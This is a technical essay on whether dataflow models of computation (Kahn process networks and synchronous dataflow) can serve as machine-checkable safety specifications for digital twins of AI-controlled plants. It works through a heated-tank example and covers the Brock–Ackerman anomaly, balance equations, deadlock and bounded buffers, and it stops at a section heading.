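# Dataflow and synchronous models of computation as checkable specifications for AI-controlled plants and their digital twins

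## The plant, the twin and the argument to be tested

A digital twin is a running model of a particular physical plant, such as a heated tank, a bottling line or a chemical reactor. Data from the plant keep the model up to date, and engineers use it to predict what the plant will do next, watch for faults or help control the plant. *Challenges in Digital Twin Development for Cyber-Physical Production Systems* (Park, Easwaran and Andalam, 2021) traces the idea to Michael Grieves in 2003.

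A model of computation is a set of rules that determine when each part of a system runs, how the parts exchange data and how the system represents time. Engineers of embedded systems, the computers inside aircraft, trains and factory machines, have several such models with exact mathematical definitions. This exactness sometimes allows a program to check that a design will never do something forbidden.

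When a neural network controls a plant's valves or heaters, the operators want to know beforehand that it won't drive the plant into a dangerous state. Testing the network on the real plant is risky, and nobody can prove a theorem directly about physical equipment. But if someone writes the plant's digital twin, including the network, in a model of computation with exact rules, then "the temperature never passes the limit" becomes a mathematical statement about the twin, which a computer may be able to prove or disprove. Whether the result makes the real plant any safer depends on several further assumptions, some of which are doubtful.

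### Plant, controller and loop

The plant is the physical process under control. A controller is a device or program that reads measurements from the plant and sets the plant's inputs, such as heater power or valve positions. Together they form a closed loop, because the controller's actions change the measurements it reads next. So a controller that looks fine on its own can still misbehave in the loop, where its small errors come back to it as inputs. Park and colleagues' architecture includes this loop in each twin, which holds a model of the plant and a model of the controller, joined by feedback and control signals.

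A learned component is a part, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training rather than from a programmer. It may be the controller or the twin's model of the plant.

Both halves fit the general form that *Rigorous design of cyber-physical systems* (Bliudze, Furic and colleagues, 2017) uses for a dynamic system, X′ = f(X, Y), where X is the current state, Y is the current input and X′ describes what comes next. For a program, X′ is the state after the next step of computation, while for a physical process it is typically the rate of change, dX/dt. Physical time also advances regardless of what anyone does, whereas logical time in a program is a counter that the software advances, and it can stall or slow down while the tank keeps heating.

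A stream is the finite or infinite sequence of values that passes along one connection, such as the readings a thermometer sends once per second. A stream function maps whole input streams to whole output streams. Its output at a given moment may depend on everything that has arrived so far, but the same input streams always give the same output streams.

### Who has the last word

AI already acts on working plants. The arrangements differ mostly in who, or what, can overrule it.

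In November 2026 the chemicals company Evonik described AI models, in use at its sites in Marl and Antwerp, that it had trained on more than a million simulated operating scenarios. The models recommend an efficient operating point within seconds for the production of 1-butene, a raw material that takes a lot of energy to separate from similar molecules. The recommendation appears on a dashboard, and the operator makes the final decision. Steam use fell by about 6% in the first applications. Evonik calls the trained models "a kind of digital twin", so the learned component here is the model of the plant.

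At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, several AI agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward) directly control the unit that removes acid gases from natural gas, according to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone*. Yokogawa, the Japanese firm that made the agents, trained them on a simulator of the plant. It then connected them to CENTUM VP, its conventional control system, so that the plant's existing safety functions still apply. Control Global's *Aramco and Yokogawa commission autonomous-control, AI agents* reports that in the first results, from 2025, the plant used 10–15% less amine and steam and operators intervened less often. Since 19 November 2026, a new release of CENTUM that supports "AI control" has included AI functions as standard, according to Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売*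 (2026).

Other announcements are vaguer about who has authority. In June, Honeywell (2026) introduced a control-room platform that makes "recommendations and automated decisions" and acts on the operator's behalf, with a live proof of concept at a petrochemical complex in Abu Dhabi. The announcement does not specify who can overrule those decisions.

The clearest division of authority is in an Ecuadorian laboratory experiment that used a twin with no AI in control. Nordqvist (2026), in *Digital twin lets operators supervise bottling equipment in laboratory test*, describes how an operator sends requests through the twin of a small filling machine. Before anything moves, a programmable logic controller, the standard industrial computer for such equipment, checks each request against its own program and decides whether to allow it.

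A check of that kind is also useful in front of a neural network. But it adds another component to the loop, with its own inputs and delays, and somebody still has to work out what the whole loop will do. The check also won't stay sound by itself. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, from the US government security agency CISA and its Australian counterpart, the Australian Signals Directorate, warns that process models can drift over time and that AI can create ways around a plant's safety processes.

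### A tank small enough to calculate

Real plants have thousands of variables. One is enough to show where the reasoning holds and where it breaks. Take a tank of liquid with a heater, and let x(k) be its temperature above the surroundings, in degrees, at second k. Each second is one tick, and from one tick to the next

x(k+1) = 0.9 x(k) + u(k).

The tank loses a tenth of its excess heat every tick and gains u(k) from the heater, where u(k) can be anything from 0 to 10. The tank starts at 60 or below and must never exceed 60. A heater stuck at full power would break this limit, taking the tank from 60 to 64 in one tick and on towards 100.

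The controller doesn't see x. It sees a sensor reading r, which is within 1 degree of x in either direction. Suppose that training has produced this rule: compute 0.5(60 − r), then clip the result to the range from 0 to 10. A very small neural network can represent the rule exactly. The usual building block of such networks is the ReLU, a unit that passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero, and two of them are enough here:

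u = ReLU(30 − 0.5r) − ReLU(20 − 0.5r).

At a reading of 20 the two terms are 20 and 10, so the heater runs at its full 10. At 50 they are 5 and 0, and above 60 both are zero. If the sensor is perfect and the tank starts at 20, the temperature goes 20, 28, 35.2, 41.7, 46.7, 48.7 and levels off at 50, where the heater's 5 per tick replaces the heat the tank loses.

The equation and the rule together make the simplest kind of twin. A working twin would also correct its estimate of x using the sensor. The plant is the actual tank, and the number 0.9 appears only in the twin.

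### Testing and proof

"The temperature never exceeds 60" is a safety property, a requirement that some bad thing never happens. If a system violates a safety property, a finite stretch of its history is enough to show it. In this case, one reading of the true temperature at 61 is enough. No finite history can show a violation of "The tank eventually reaches 45", because the tank might still reach 45 later.

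The run from 20 to 50 tested one start with one sequence of sensor errors (all zero), and it produced no violation over six ticks. Running many more tests is often worthwhile, but they cannot cover every case. The start can be any number up to 60, and the sensor can be off by any amount up to a degree at every tick, so there are infinitely many possible histories, and each continues without end. One failing test would show that a violation is possible, but a passing test rules one out only for the run it covers.

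A proof covers every history at once, usually by means of an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that each step preserves. For example, consider a simpler controller that can output any value up to 6. If x is at most 60 now, then at the next tick it is at most 0.9 × 60 + 6 = 60. Since x starts at no more than 60, this proves without simulation that it never exceeds 60, whatever the sensor does.

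That proof doesn't cover the learned rule, which outputs more than 6 whenever the reading is below 48. A proof for the network has to use the fact that it heats hard only when the tank is cool, which means analysing the inside of the network or at least bounding its output. Bliudze and colleagues compare the invariant of a program to the conservation of energy in a weight on a spring. The same physical laws apply to all systems of a kind, whereas each program has its own laws, which its designers imposed and which are hard to recover afterwards. The problem is worse for a trained network, because no designer wrote its law down.

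### The argument

The case for using such a twin as a specification that a machine can check comes down to five premises.

1. A network of stream functions has exactly one behaviour.
2. A real machine can produce that behaviour in bounded memory and on time.
3. The learned component is such a function.
4. The loop's safety follows from checks that someone can actually carry out.
5. The plant behaves like the twin within a stated margin.

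So what one proves of the twin holds of the plant.

"Exactly one behaviour" in the first premise means one for each choice of inputs. The sensor error is an uncontrolled input, so the tank's twin has a separate temperature history for each combination of starting point and error sequence, and the safety claim has to hold for all of them. The premise excludes results that also depend on the order in which a computer runs the parts. If results could depend on that order, a proof would also have to cover every possible schedule, and a test that passed once could later fail with the same inputs. A theorem that Gilles Kahn published in 1974 shows that this cannot happen in a certain class of networks.

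Mathematical streams can be infinite, and the queues that hold them can grow without limit. The second premise is needed because computers have fixed memory and the tank's temperature keeps changing while the controller computes. If the controller takes 1.2 seconds to answer, its answer is based on an outdated temperature. In the bottling experiment, Nordqvist reports an average of 302 milliseconds for the full trip from an operator's request to the new machine state on the twin's display. That would fit within the tank's one-second tick, but the average doesn't limit how long a single trip can take, and one of the hundred command cycles did not complete. Park and colleagues insist on worst-case timing for plants where timing matters. They add that many published designs for twins send their data through the cloud and over networks that don't guarantee timing.

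The two-ReLU network satisfies the third premise, at least on paper, because the same reading always produces the same heating. Larger systems may not. A system that draws random numbers gives different outputs for the same inputs, unless the random numbers count as an input. If a system keeps learning after installation, its outputs for the same inputs will also change over time.

The fourth premise is about computing time. A proof is no use if a computer would need longer than the plant's lifetime to find it. The standard hope is to check each part against a short statement of what it assumes and what it guarantees (for the tank, a limit on heating that depends on the reading) and then combine the results. It is unclear whether a trained network can be described by a statement that is both short and true.

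All four of these concern mathematics and software. Someone who accepts them but rejects the fifth has shown only that the simulation is safe. Suppose the real tank is better insulated than its twin and keeps 0.92 of its heat per tick, where the equation has 0.9. The dull controller, with its cap of 6, then takes the tank from 60 to 61.2 in one tick and eventually towards 75. The proof contains no error, but it applies to a tank that keeps 0.9 of its heat.

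Even when the fifth premise is true, the calculation has to include the margin between the plant and the twin. If the twin never passes 60 degrees and the plant stays within 1 degree of it, then the plant never passes 61. To show that the plant never passes 60, one has to prove that the twin never passes 59, which also means starting the twin no higher than 59. The margin itself has to come from measurements of the plant, which are tests, because a proof about the twin can't establish it.

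### Eight models compared in 2021

The plan still requires choosing a model of computation. The survey by Park and colleagues compared eight candidates for factory twins by whether each could express physical time, hierarchy (large parts made of smaller ones), concurrency, data, and the differential equations that describe continuous motion.

None of the eight had every feature. Finite-state machines, which list a system's modes and the jumps between them, suit little beyond on-off control. Petri nets describe concurrent activities well, but the basic version lacks data and timing. Separate extensions add data and timing, but neither captures continuous change. The synchronous reactive model, in which all parts react together at each tick, has a firm mathematical basis and good verification tools. But its time is only logical, and its single global clock makes it a poor fit for large distributed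 systems. A looser variant lets several synchronous subsystems run at their own pace and exchange messages, but most of its languages still leave out real time and continuous physics. Timed automata add clocks that measure physical time. Hybrid automata include differential equations but don't directly support hierarchy or concurrency.

Park and colleagues concluded that a twin needs several models in combination, and their case study shows how the connection between models can fail. They modelled a robot that lifts pallets along three axes, using a Petri net for the sequence of moves and a hybrid automaton for the motion along an axis. When the robot arrives, the automaton emits an event and the net moves to the next step. The net must receive every such event, or the twin will still show the robot moving after it has stopped.

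They also listed the gap between a twin and its plant as an open problem, which is the fifth premise in different words. In one of their examples, an item moves along a conveyor belt between two light sensors. The twin can only estimate the item's position from the speed of the motor, and it does not record anything unexpected that happens on the way. They discussed machine learning mainly as data analysis alongside the twin and left open whether it belongs inside the twin. Their comparison did not include a neural controller in the loop.

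Nor were Kahn's process networks or the fixed-rate dataflow that grew out of them, although these bear most directly on the first two premises. The survey's list of tools does include the phrase "synchronous dataflow", next to Lustre and SCADE Suite, but those are synchronous languages, which work differently from fixed-rate dataflow despite the name.

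## Kahn process networks: one behaviour for any schedule

When several programs run at once on one computer, a scheduler chooses which runs next, and its choice can differ from one execution to the next. This is usually harmless, but sometimes two possible actions conflict and the outcome depends on which happens first. *A Survey on Parallelism and Determinism* (Gonnord, Henrio and colleagues, 2022) defines this situation as a race condition.

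Kahn's 1974 theorem is about a small language for parallel programs in which races cannot affect the results. In *An Extended Survey and a Comparison Framework for Dataflow Models of Computation*, Roumage, Azaiez and colleagues (2025) credit Kahn and Jack Dennis with independently creating the first mathematically grounded, graph-based models of computation. Nearly fifty dataflow models now belong to that family.

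### Processes, channels and waiting

A Kahn network consists of sequential processes, which are ordinary programs that each do one thing at a time, joined by channels. A channel is a queue of unlimited length that carries values from exactly one process to exactly one other, in the order they entered. A process can put a value on an output channel, which always succeeds immediately, or get the next value from an input channel. If the input channel is empty, the process waits until a value arrives. It can't check whether a channel holds a value before reading from it, and it can't wait on two channels together and take whichever value comes first.

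According to *A Formal Model of Non-determinate Dataflow Computation* (Brock, 1983), these restrictions remove two kinds of race. The order in which values arrive on different channels cannot affect which one is read next, because the program fixes which channel it reads next. Values on the same channel cannot overtake or overwrite each other, because the channel is a queue that never fills up.

The tank's twin needs only two processes. The tank process stores the temperature x, initially 40, and starts by putting this value on channel X. It then repeats three steps: get a heating value u from channel U, replace x with 0.9x + u, and put the new x on X. The controller process repeatedly gets a reading r from X, applies the learned rule (0.5(60 − r), clipped), and puts the result on U. For now the sensor is exact, so the reading equals the temperature.

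### The behaviour as a fixed point

Kahn's method describes each process as a function from its entire input streams to its entire output streams, ignoring the individual steps. Analysing these functions mathematically requires a way to compare streams.

A stream X is a prefix of a stream Y, written X ⊑ Y, if Y begins with X. For example, (40, 46) is a prefix of (40, 46, 48.4), but neither of (40, 46) and (40, 47) is a prefix of the other. The empty stream, written Λ, is a prefix of every stream. If each stream in a sequence is a prefix of the next, the sequence has a limit, which is the shortest stream that has all of them as prefixes. The limit may be infinite.

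A function f is monotone if X ⊑ Y implies f(X) ⊑ f(Y). More input can lengthen the output but can't change earlier output, just as a process can't take back a value it has put on a channel. A monotone function is continuous if its output for the limit of a growing sequence of inputs is the limit of its outputs for those inputs. Each value output for an infinite input is therefore already output for some finite beginning of it. For example, a function that outputs "alarm" for every infinite stream and nothing for any finite one is monotone but not continuous. No machine could compute it, because at any moment the machine has read only a finite stream, for which the function outputs nothing. Every process written under Kahn's rules computes a continuous function.

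Let T be the function of the tank process and C that of the controller. The network then comes down to two equations, X = T(U) and U = C(X), or, after substitution,

X = T(C(X)).

A solution of this equation is a fixed point, a stream that comes back unchanged after passing through both processes. To find one, start with nothing on the channel and apply the right-hand side repeatedly:

T(C(Λ)) = 40

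T(C(40)) = 40, 46

T(C(40, 46)) = 40, 46, 48.4

With no reading, the controller outputs nothing, but the tank process outputs its initial 40. At 40 the controller outputs 10, so the next temperature is 0.9 × 40 + 10 = 46. At 46 it outputs 7, so the next is 0.9 × 46 + 7 = 48.4. The next temperatures are 49.36 and 49.744, and they approach 50. Each approximation is a prefix of the next, and their limit is the twin's infinite temperature history.

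The same construction works for any Kahn network. We collect the streams on all the channels into one list, and combine all the processes into one continuous function F on such lists. Since Λ is a prefix of every list, Λ ⊑ F(Λ). Applying F repeatedly to both sides gives F(Λ) ⊑ F(F(Λ)) ⊑ …, so the approximations grow towards a limit L. Continuity then yields F(L) = L. If Y is any fixed point, then Λ ⊑ Y, and applying F to both sides n times gives Fⁿ(Λ) ⊑ Y for every n, so L ⊑ Y. Thus L is the least fixed point, which is unique.

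That proof involves no schedule, so we still have to show that a running computer produces L. At every moment, whatever the order of execution, the values that have appeared on the channels form a prefix of L. This is true at the start, when the channels are empty. It stays true because each process's function is monotone, so a process that has read only a prefix of what L contains can write only a prefix of what L contains. No schedule can therefore produce a value that isn't in L. A schedule can still fall short of L if it leaves a process that is ready to run waiting forever. If every ready process eventually gets its turn, the run cannot stop short of L, because some process would still have output to produce.

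Abramsky (1989) points out in *A Generalized Kahn Principle for Abstract Asynchronous Networks* that Kahn never proved this last step or formally defined how the networks execute, although nobody seriously doubted the result. Brock credits Faustini with a proof, and Lynch and Stark (1988) gave another in *A Proof of the Kahn Principle for Input/Output Automata*, modelling processes as automata. Paulin-Mohring formalised Kahn's semantics in the proof assistant Rocq in 2009, according to *Denotation-based Compositional Compiler Verification* (2024).

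Kahn process networks are determinate, meaning that the same inputs produce the same outputs under every order of execution. Any sensor errors arrive on their own channel, so one test of the twin with a given stream of errors covers every schedule.

### A loop with nothing in it

The loop can start only because the tank process outputs 40 before reading anything. Suppose the process still stores 40 but waits for a heating value before it outputs any temperature. Then T(Λ) = Λ and C(Λ) = Λ, so every approximation is the empty stream, and the least fixed point is Λ. When the program runs, it deadlocks because the controller is waiting for a temperature from the tank process, which is waiting for a heating value from the controller.

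The altered equation has other solutions, including one that starts with 44. At a reading of 44 the controller would output 8, and 0.9 × 40 + 8 = 44. But that temperature depends on the controller's output, so the controller would need the reading before it exists. No sequence of steps can produce this solution, which is why Kahn's semantics takes the least fixed point rather than an arbitrary solution.

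Determinacy also applies to deadlock, so a Kahn network that gets stuck on some input gets stuck after producing the same values on every run. Some related models prevent deadlocks caused by a missing initial value. In the clocked networks of *Network algebra for synchronous dataflow* (2013), for example, every output port must have an initial value ready for the first tick.

### Why the parts can't be joined just anyhow

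A network of predictable parts can be unpredictable, depending on how the parts communicate. *Determinacy with Priorities up to Clocks* (2026) gives a small example from Robin Milner's general theory of communicating processes. Two senders share one receiver. One sender performs action a after the receiver has accepted its message, and the other performs action b after the receiver has accepted its message. Each of the three parts has only one course of action, but once the receiver has accepted a message, the system may be ready for a or ready for b, depending on which sender the message came from.

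Kahn's channels rule this out because each has a single writer. Brock cites Patil's proof that determinate systems stay determinate when connected this way. *Operational methods in semantics* (2025) reaches the same conclusion by translating Kahn networks into Milner's theory and showing that they are confluent, meaning that runs that diverge can always rejoin.

### Three things engineers want to do

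The restrictions on reading are severe, and control engineers have good reasons to break them.

A controller might check whether a reading has arrived and switch the heater off if none has, which is sensible protection against a broken sensor cable. It outputs 0 if the channel is empty and 10 if the reading 40 is already there. The stream containing just 0 is not a prefix of the stream containing just 10, so adding input has changed the output instead of only extending it, and the controller isn't monotone. Its output isn't even a function of its input stream, because whether it finds the channel empty depends on the schedule.

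One repair is to have the sensor process send a value at every tick, either a reading or a marker for "no reading", and have the controller wait for that value. David Park used such markers, called hiatons, to represent the passing of time in a theory of unrestricted dataflow. Brock objects that hiatons carry too much detail, because a process that copies its input no longer has the same description as two such processes in a row. The extra detail seems worth accepting for a heater, where the number of ticks without a reading matters. But the repair works only if something reliably sends the marker, which the sensor process cannot do through a cut cable. Some device that is not a Kahn process has to measure time and turn the silence into a value.

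Another common design lets the controller use the latest value, so that it doesn't work through a queue of old temperatures. The sensor writes each reading into a single memory cell, overwriting the old one, and the controller reads the cell whenever it runs. In the twin, the result then depends on how often each process runs. If the two alternate, the temperatures are 40, 46, 48.4 and so on, as before. If the tank process keeps running while the cell still holds 40, the heater stays at 10 and the temperatures are 40, 46, 51.4, 56.3, 60.6. Using one reading for four ticks is enough to exceed the limit of 60, even though neither program contains an error, and a test in which the processes alternated would not reveal the problem.

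Robotics has the same difficulty. *Retriever* (2026), which describes a system for programming robots that handle objects, notes that real-time constraints force robotics to depart from Kahn's model by limiting buffers and dropping data. The system treats the program as a graph of stream processes and makes the rules for buffering and synchronisation explicit and deterministic. For example, the rule "keep every third reading" is deterministic, and a Kahn process can carry it out, but "keep the newest reading at each check" is deterministic only if the timing of the checks is part of the input.

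The last case is a merge. A tank may have two thermometers, A and B, and the controller should handle each reading as soon as it arrives. If A sends 50 and then 51, and B sends 70, a merge can output (50, 51, 70), (50, 70, 51) or (70, 50, 51). A merge is fair if every value that arrives eventually comes out.

No Kahn process can be a fair merge. Suppose A sends 50 forever and B sends nothing. A fair merge must pass on every value it receives, so its output is 50, 50, 50, ... Now suppose B sends a single 70 instead. If the merge were monotone, its new output would have to extend the old one. Nothing can be added to the end of an infinite stream, so the output would stay the same and the 70 would never appear.

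A process that reads A and B in strict alternation obeys Kahn's rules, but it stops forever if thermometer B breaks. Brock makes the same point with a shared printer. If a determinate system always serves Alice before Zane, Zane may wait forever for Alice to print something. So determinacy and responsiveness conflict here, and the theorem guarantees only determinacy.

### The Brock–Ackerman anomaly

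Perhaps one could allow merges and still keep most of Kahn's theory. An obvious attempt is to describe each component by a relation that lists, for every input, all the outputs the component might produce. Brock calls this the component's history relation.

Kahn's method needs an order in which more input never gives a lesser result, but no such order exists for sets of possible outputs. Brock shows this with two programs, each containing a merge. EitherStream picks one of its two input streams and copies it out. With nothing on the left and a 5 on the right, its set of possible outputs is {Λ, 5}, where Λ is the empty stream. With a 5 on both sides the set is {5}, so {Λ, 5} must rank below {5}. FirstFiveOnTwo merges its inputs and outputs a 5 if the first merged value is 5, and otherwise nothing. With nothing on the left and a 5 on the right, its set is {5}. If a 6 then arrives on the left,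 the 6 may come first, and the set becomes {Λ, 5}. So {5} must also rank below {Λ, 5}, which is impossible because two different sets can't each rank below the other.

No other method can work out what a network does from the history relations of its parts alone, either. Brock and Ackerman (1981) showed this in *Scenarios* with two components that have identical history relations. When they put each component into the same larger network, the two resulting networks behaved differently. Brock's thesis works through the example in full.

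Both components have a left and a right input. Each input leads to a duplicator, which outputs its first value twice and ignores the rest. A merge interleaves the two duplicators' outputs, and a final process passes on the first two merged values. The components differ only in this final process. The prompt component's final process outputs each value as soon as it arrives, while the waiting component's holds the first value until the second arrives and then outputs both.

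When the inputs are separate, an outside observer cannot tell the two components apart by their streams. With no input, both output nothing. With only x on the left, both output x x, and with only y on the right, both output y y. With x on the left and y on the right, both can output x x, x y, y x or y y. The component that waits for a second value always receives one, because the duplicators guarantee that a second value follows the first.

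Now connect each component's output to a process that multiplies by five, and feed the result back to the component's right input. Then send a single 1 to the left input.

In the prompt component, the left duplicator produces 1 1. Nothing has arrived on the right, so the merge passes on a 1, which leaves the component at once. That 1 comes back round the loop as a 5, and the right duplicator produces 5 5. The merge may now take either the remaining 1 or a 5, so the possible outputs are 1 1 and 1 5.

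In the waiting component, the merge again passes on a 1, but the final process holds it. Because the component has not yet output anything, nothing has gone round the loop, and the merge can only take the other 1 next. A 5 arrives only after that, so the only possible output is 1 1.

Kok's *A Fully Abstract Semantics for Data Flow Nets* gives a version in which the loop adds one. The network's output can then start with 1 2 in one case but only with 1 1 in the other.

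This is a problem for anyone who wants to check a plant part by part. Suppose an engineer proves that a loop containing the waiting component never outputs a 5. If the engineer then replaces that component with the prompt one, the proof no longer holds, even if the two components have the same possible outputs for every possible input. In a Kahn network, this kind of substitution is safe because components with the same function give the same equations, which have the same least fixed point.

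As Abramsky notes, the history relation records the order of values on each channel but no causal links between channels, so it does not show which values on one channel had to exist before those on another. Brock and Ackerman's scenarios add those links to each pair of input and output streams. When the waiting component outputs 1 5, both output values depend on the 5 at the right input. Closing the loop would make that 5 depend on itself, so the rules for combining scenarios exclude the case. In the prompt component, the first output depends only on the 1 at the left input, so closing the loop creates no circular dependency.

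Scenarios may record more than is necessary. Kok divided each stream into a sequence of finite chunks, some possibly empty, which roughly shows the order of events, and proved that this is the least information that makes substitution safe. More recently, Silva, Fernet and Traytel developed a theory of such networks in the proof assistant Isabelle, in *Nondeterministic Asynchronous Dataflow in Isabelle/HOL*. They compare components using weak bisimilarity, which requires each component to be able to match whatever the other can do next, ignoring unobservable internal steps. They proved that components equivalent in this sense remain equivalent inside larger networks, including those with feedback.

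So a twin with a merge can still be analysed, but Kahn's theorem doesn't support the first premise for it. A checker has to cover every order of arrival and compare components by more than their inputs and outputs.

### What one behaviour leaves open

A determinate twin can still be wrong. If training had left the controller with a target of 80, so that it computed 0.5(80 − r), the tank would settle at about 66.7 on every run and under every schedule. Determinacy makes such an error easy to reproduce, and therefore much easier to find, but does not prevent it.

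Kahn's theorem also doesn't cover when values appear. Roumage and colleagues distinguish functional determinism, where the outputs depend only on the inputs, from temporal determinism, where each part also runs in a fixed window of time. Kahn networks are functionally deterministic. The twin produces 40, 46, 48.4 whether the controller takes a millisecond or an hour to compute each answer, because the tank process waits for the answer, which a real tank would not do. The model also excludes processes that measure delays. Brock's example of a system that is not determinate outputs the number of microseconds between its first two inputs.

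Channels in Kahn's model can hold any number of values, but a real computer has limited memory. In the tank loop, each channel holds at most one value because neither process can get ahead of the other. Suppose another process copies every temperature to a logger, which handles only nine values in the time the loop takes to produce ten. At one tick per second, the logger's queue grows by 8,640 values a day, and the computer eventually runs out of memory.

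No program can examine any Kahn network and tell whether its queues are bounded, meaning that they stay within some limit. UT Austin's *Introduction to Process Networks* explains that a Kahn network amounts to a set of Turing machines (idealised computers with unlimited memory) joined by one-way tapes, so both termination and bounded memory are undecidable. Suppose a process runs an arbitrary program M one step at a time and, after each step, puts a value on a channel whose reader is stuck waiting for something else. The queue on that channel stops growing if M halts and grows forever if it doesn't. A program that could always tell whether the queue stays bounded could therefore always tell whether M halts, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

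Limiting the size of a queue can cause a deadlock. Suppose one process writes two values to channel P and then one to channel Q, while another reads Q first and then P. With room for two values on P, both finish. With room for only one, the writer waits for space on P, the reader waits for a value on Q, and the network deadlocks, which would not happen in Kahn's original model. To handle this, a scheduler can start with small queues and enlarge one only when a full queue blocks progress. UT Austin's notes accept searching for queue sizes during the run, because many process networks are meant to run forever anyway. The search may find a way to run the network in bounded memory, but it can't guarantee beforehand that the memory will suffice.

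Boundedness is undecidable for Kahn networks in general, but many individual networks, such as the tank loop, are easy to bound. The undecidability arises because a process can decide how many values to read and write based on its data. If every process instead reads and writes a fixed number of values each time it runs, a computer can determine before the network starts whether it is bounded.

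## Synchronous dataflow: fixed rates and bounded buffers

The synchronous dataflow model makes this restriction. Lee and Messerschmitt (1987) developed its theory in *Static Scheduling of Synchronous Data Flow Programs for Digital Signal Processing*, for programs that process long streams of samples and whose parts may run at different sample rates.

A component runs in separate steps called firings. At each firing, it takes a fixed number of values from each input channel and puts a fixed number on each output channel. The designer knows these numbers, called rates, before the program starts. A component can fire whenever its input channels hold enough values. The channels are still Kahn's unlimited queues, so each component is a Kahn process, and the order of firings can't affect the values.

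"Synchronous" here means only that the rates are fixed. Unlike the parts of a Lustre program, the components share no common tick, and one may fire four times while another fires once.

The specification doesn't include the order of firings, or schedule, as Bhattacharyya and Wolf (2025) explain in *Tools and Methodologies for System-Level Design*, so a compiler can choose one. They list LabVIEW among the commercial tools whose rules match or closely resemble synchronous dataflow, and note that Simulink, which many control engineers use, is somewhat related.

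### A tank loop with several rates

Suppose the sensor is noisy, so the controller should act on the mean of several readings. The twin's loop now has four components:

- The sensor takes one temperature and emits one reading.
- The averager takes four readings and emits their mean.
- The controller takes one mean and emits two heater commands.
- The actuator takes one command and returns two temperatures to the sensor.

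The actuator component contains the tank's equation. It holds each command for two ticks and outputs the temperature after each of them.

If the loop is to run forever in limited memory, there should be a cycle of firings after which every channel holds as many values as before. Let s, a, c and h be the numbers of times that the sensor, averager, controller and actuator (the heater) fire in one cycle. Each channel gives one equation, with the values its writer produces on the left and the values its reader consumes on the right:

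s = 4a

a = c

2c = h

2h = s

These are the balance equations. Their smallest positive whole-number solution is the repetition vector, (s, a, c, h) = (4, 1, 1, 2). Larger whole-number multiples of it are also solutions, but they describe several cycles in a row.

The same equations can be written as a topology matrix with a row for each channel and a column for each component. Its entries are positive for production and negative for consumption.

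| Channel | Sensor | Averager | Controller | Actuator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readings | 1 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| Means | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Commands | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| Temperatures | −1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

If Γ is this matrix and q is the column of firing counts, the balance equations are Γq = 0. According to UT Austin's *Topology Matrices*, the matrix of a connected graph with n components has rank n or n − 1, where the rank is the number of independent rows. Rank n − 1 gives a repetition vector, while rank n leaves only the solution in which nothing fires. Here n is 4, and the rows multiplied by 1, 4, 2 and 1 add up to zero, so they aren't independent and the rank is 3.

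A program can find the firing counts by following the channels instead of using matrix algebra. If the sensor fires once, the averager must fire 1/4 times, the controller 1/4 and the actuator 1/2. The last channel requires the sensor to fire 2 × 1/2 = 1 time, which agrees with the starting assumption. Multiplying all the counts by 4 removes the fractions. The running time grows linearly with the size of the graph.

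### Three commands instead of two

If the controller instead emits three commands per firing, the third equation becomes 3c = h. The first two equations still give s = 4c, but the last now gives s = 2h = 6c. So 4c = 6c, which means c and all the other variables are zero. The graph is inconsistent, and no repeating cycle exists.

If someone runs it anyway, each firing of the controller uses up four temperatures and leads to six new ones. With the sensor firing once per second, the queue of temperatures grows by 43,200 values a day. The twin would be useless well before it ran out of memory. Every three commands cover six seconds of simulated time but are based on only four seconds of readings, so the simulated tank runs ahead of its sensor. After a day, the controller would be responding to temperatures from twelve simulated hours earlier.

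If the controller instead emits one command, each round uses four temperatures and returns only two, so the loop soon stops for lack of input. Checking the balance equations reveals both mistakes without running anything.

### Enough values to start

Even though the equations have a solution, the loop deadlocks if its channels all start empty, like the Kahn loop without its initial 40. The feedback channel from the actuator to the sensor needs four initial temperatures, because the averager can't fire until it has four readings. The table shows the number of values on each channel during one cycle.

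| After | Temperatures | Readings | Means | Commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sensor fires four times | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Averager fires once | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Controller fires once | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Actuator fires twice | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The counts are back where they began, so the cycle can repeat forever. With only three initial temperatures, the sensor fires three times and then everything stops.

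This table is also the deadlock test. A program works through one cycle, tracking only the number of values in each channel. It needs to try only one order of firings because, as Ghamarian, Geilen and colleagues (2006) note in *Liveness and Boundedness of Synchronous Data Flow Graphs*, if one order leads to deadlock, all of them do.

UT Austin says that a connected graph has a periodic schedule if and only if its topology matrix has rank n − 1, where n is the number of actors. That condition is necessary but not sufficient, because the matrix leaves out initial values. The loop with three initial temperatures deadlocks, even though it has the same matrix as the loop with four.

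Ghamarian and colleagues show that, for graphs of any shape, all components can keep firing forever in bounded memory exactly when the balance equations have a positive solution and no strongly connected part deadlocks. A part is strongly connected if one can follow the channels from any component in it to any other, as in the tank loop. A deadlocked part can also cause an overflow if a component upstream keeps sending it data.

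### Memory under every schedule

For the tank loop there is an even stronger result. Let T, R, M and K be the numbers of temperatures, readings, means and commands waiting on the four channels. Then, whatever has fired so far,

T + R + 4M + 2K = 4.

The weights 1, 1, 4 and 2 are the multipliers that made the matrix rows add up to zero. They are also the number of ticks that a temperature, a reading, a mean and a command each stand for. The weighted total stays at four because the sensor replaces one temperature with one reading, the averager replaces four readings with one mean, the controller replaces one mean with two commands, and the actuator replaces each command with two temperatures. The channels therefore never hold more than four temperatures, four readings, one mean or two commands, so a computer can set aside eleven memory slots and never need more.

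No schedule can exceed these limits. More generally, Ghamarian and colleagues state that a graph in which every component can keep firing is bounded under all schedules exactly when it is consistent and strongly connected.

A logger outside the loop doesn't have this protection. Suppose the sensor also sends each reading to the slow logger from the Kahn network, which takes one reading per firing. The balance equations have a solution in which the logger fires four times per cycle, and a schedule that makes the loop wait for the logger needs little memory. But if every component fires as soon as it can, the logger's queue grows forever, as it did in the Kahn network. The queues then stay bounded only if every reader can keep up with its writer. A twin that follows a working tank can't make the loop wait, so that schedule works only for an offline simulation.

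### Speed

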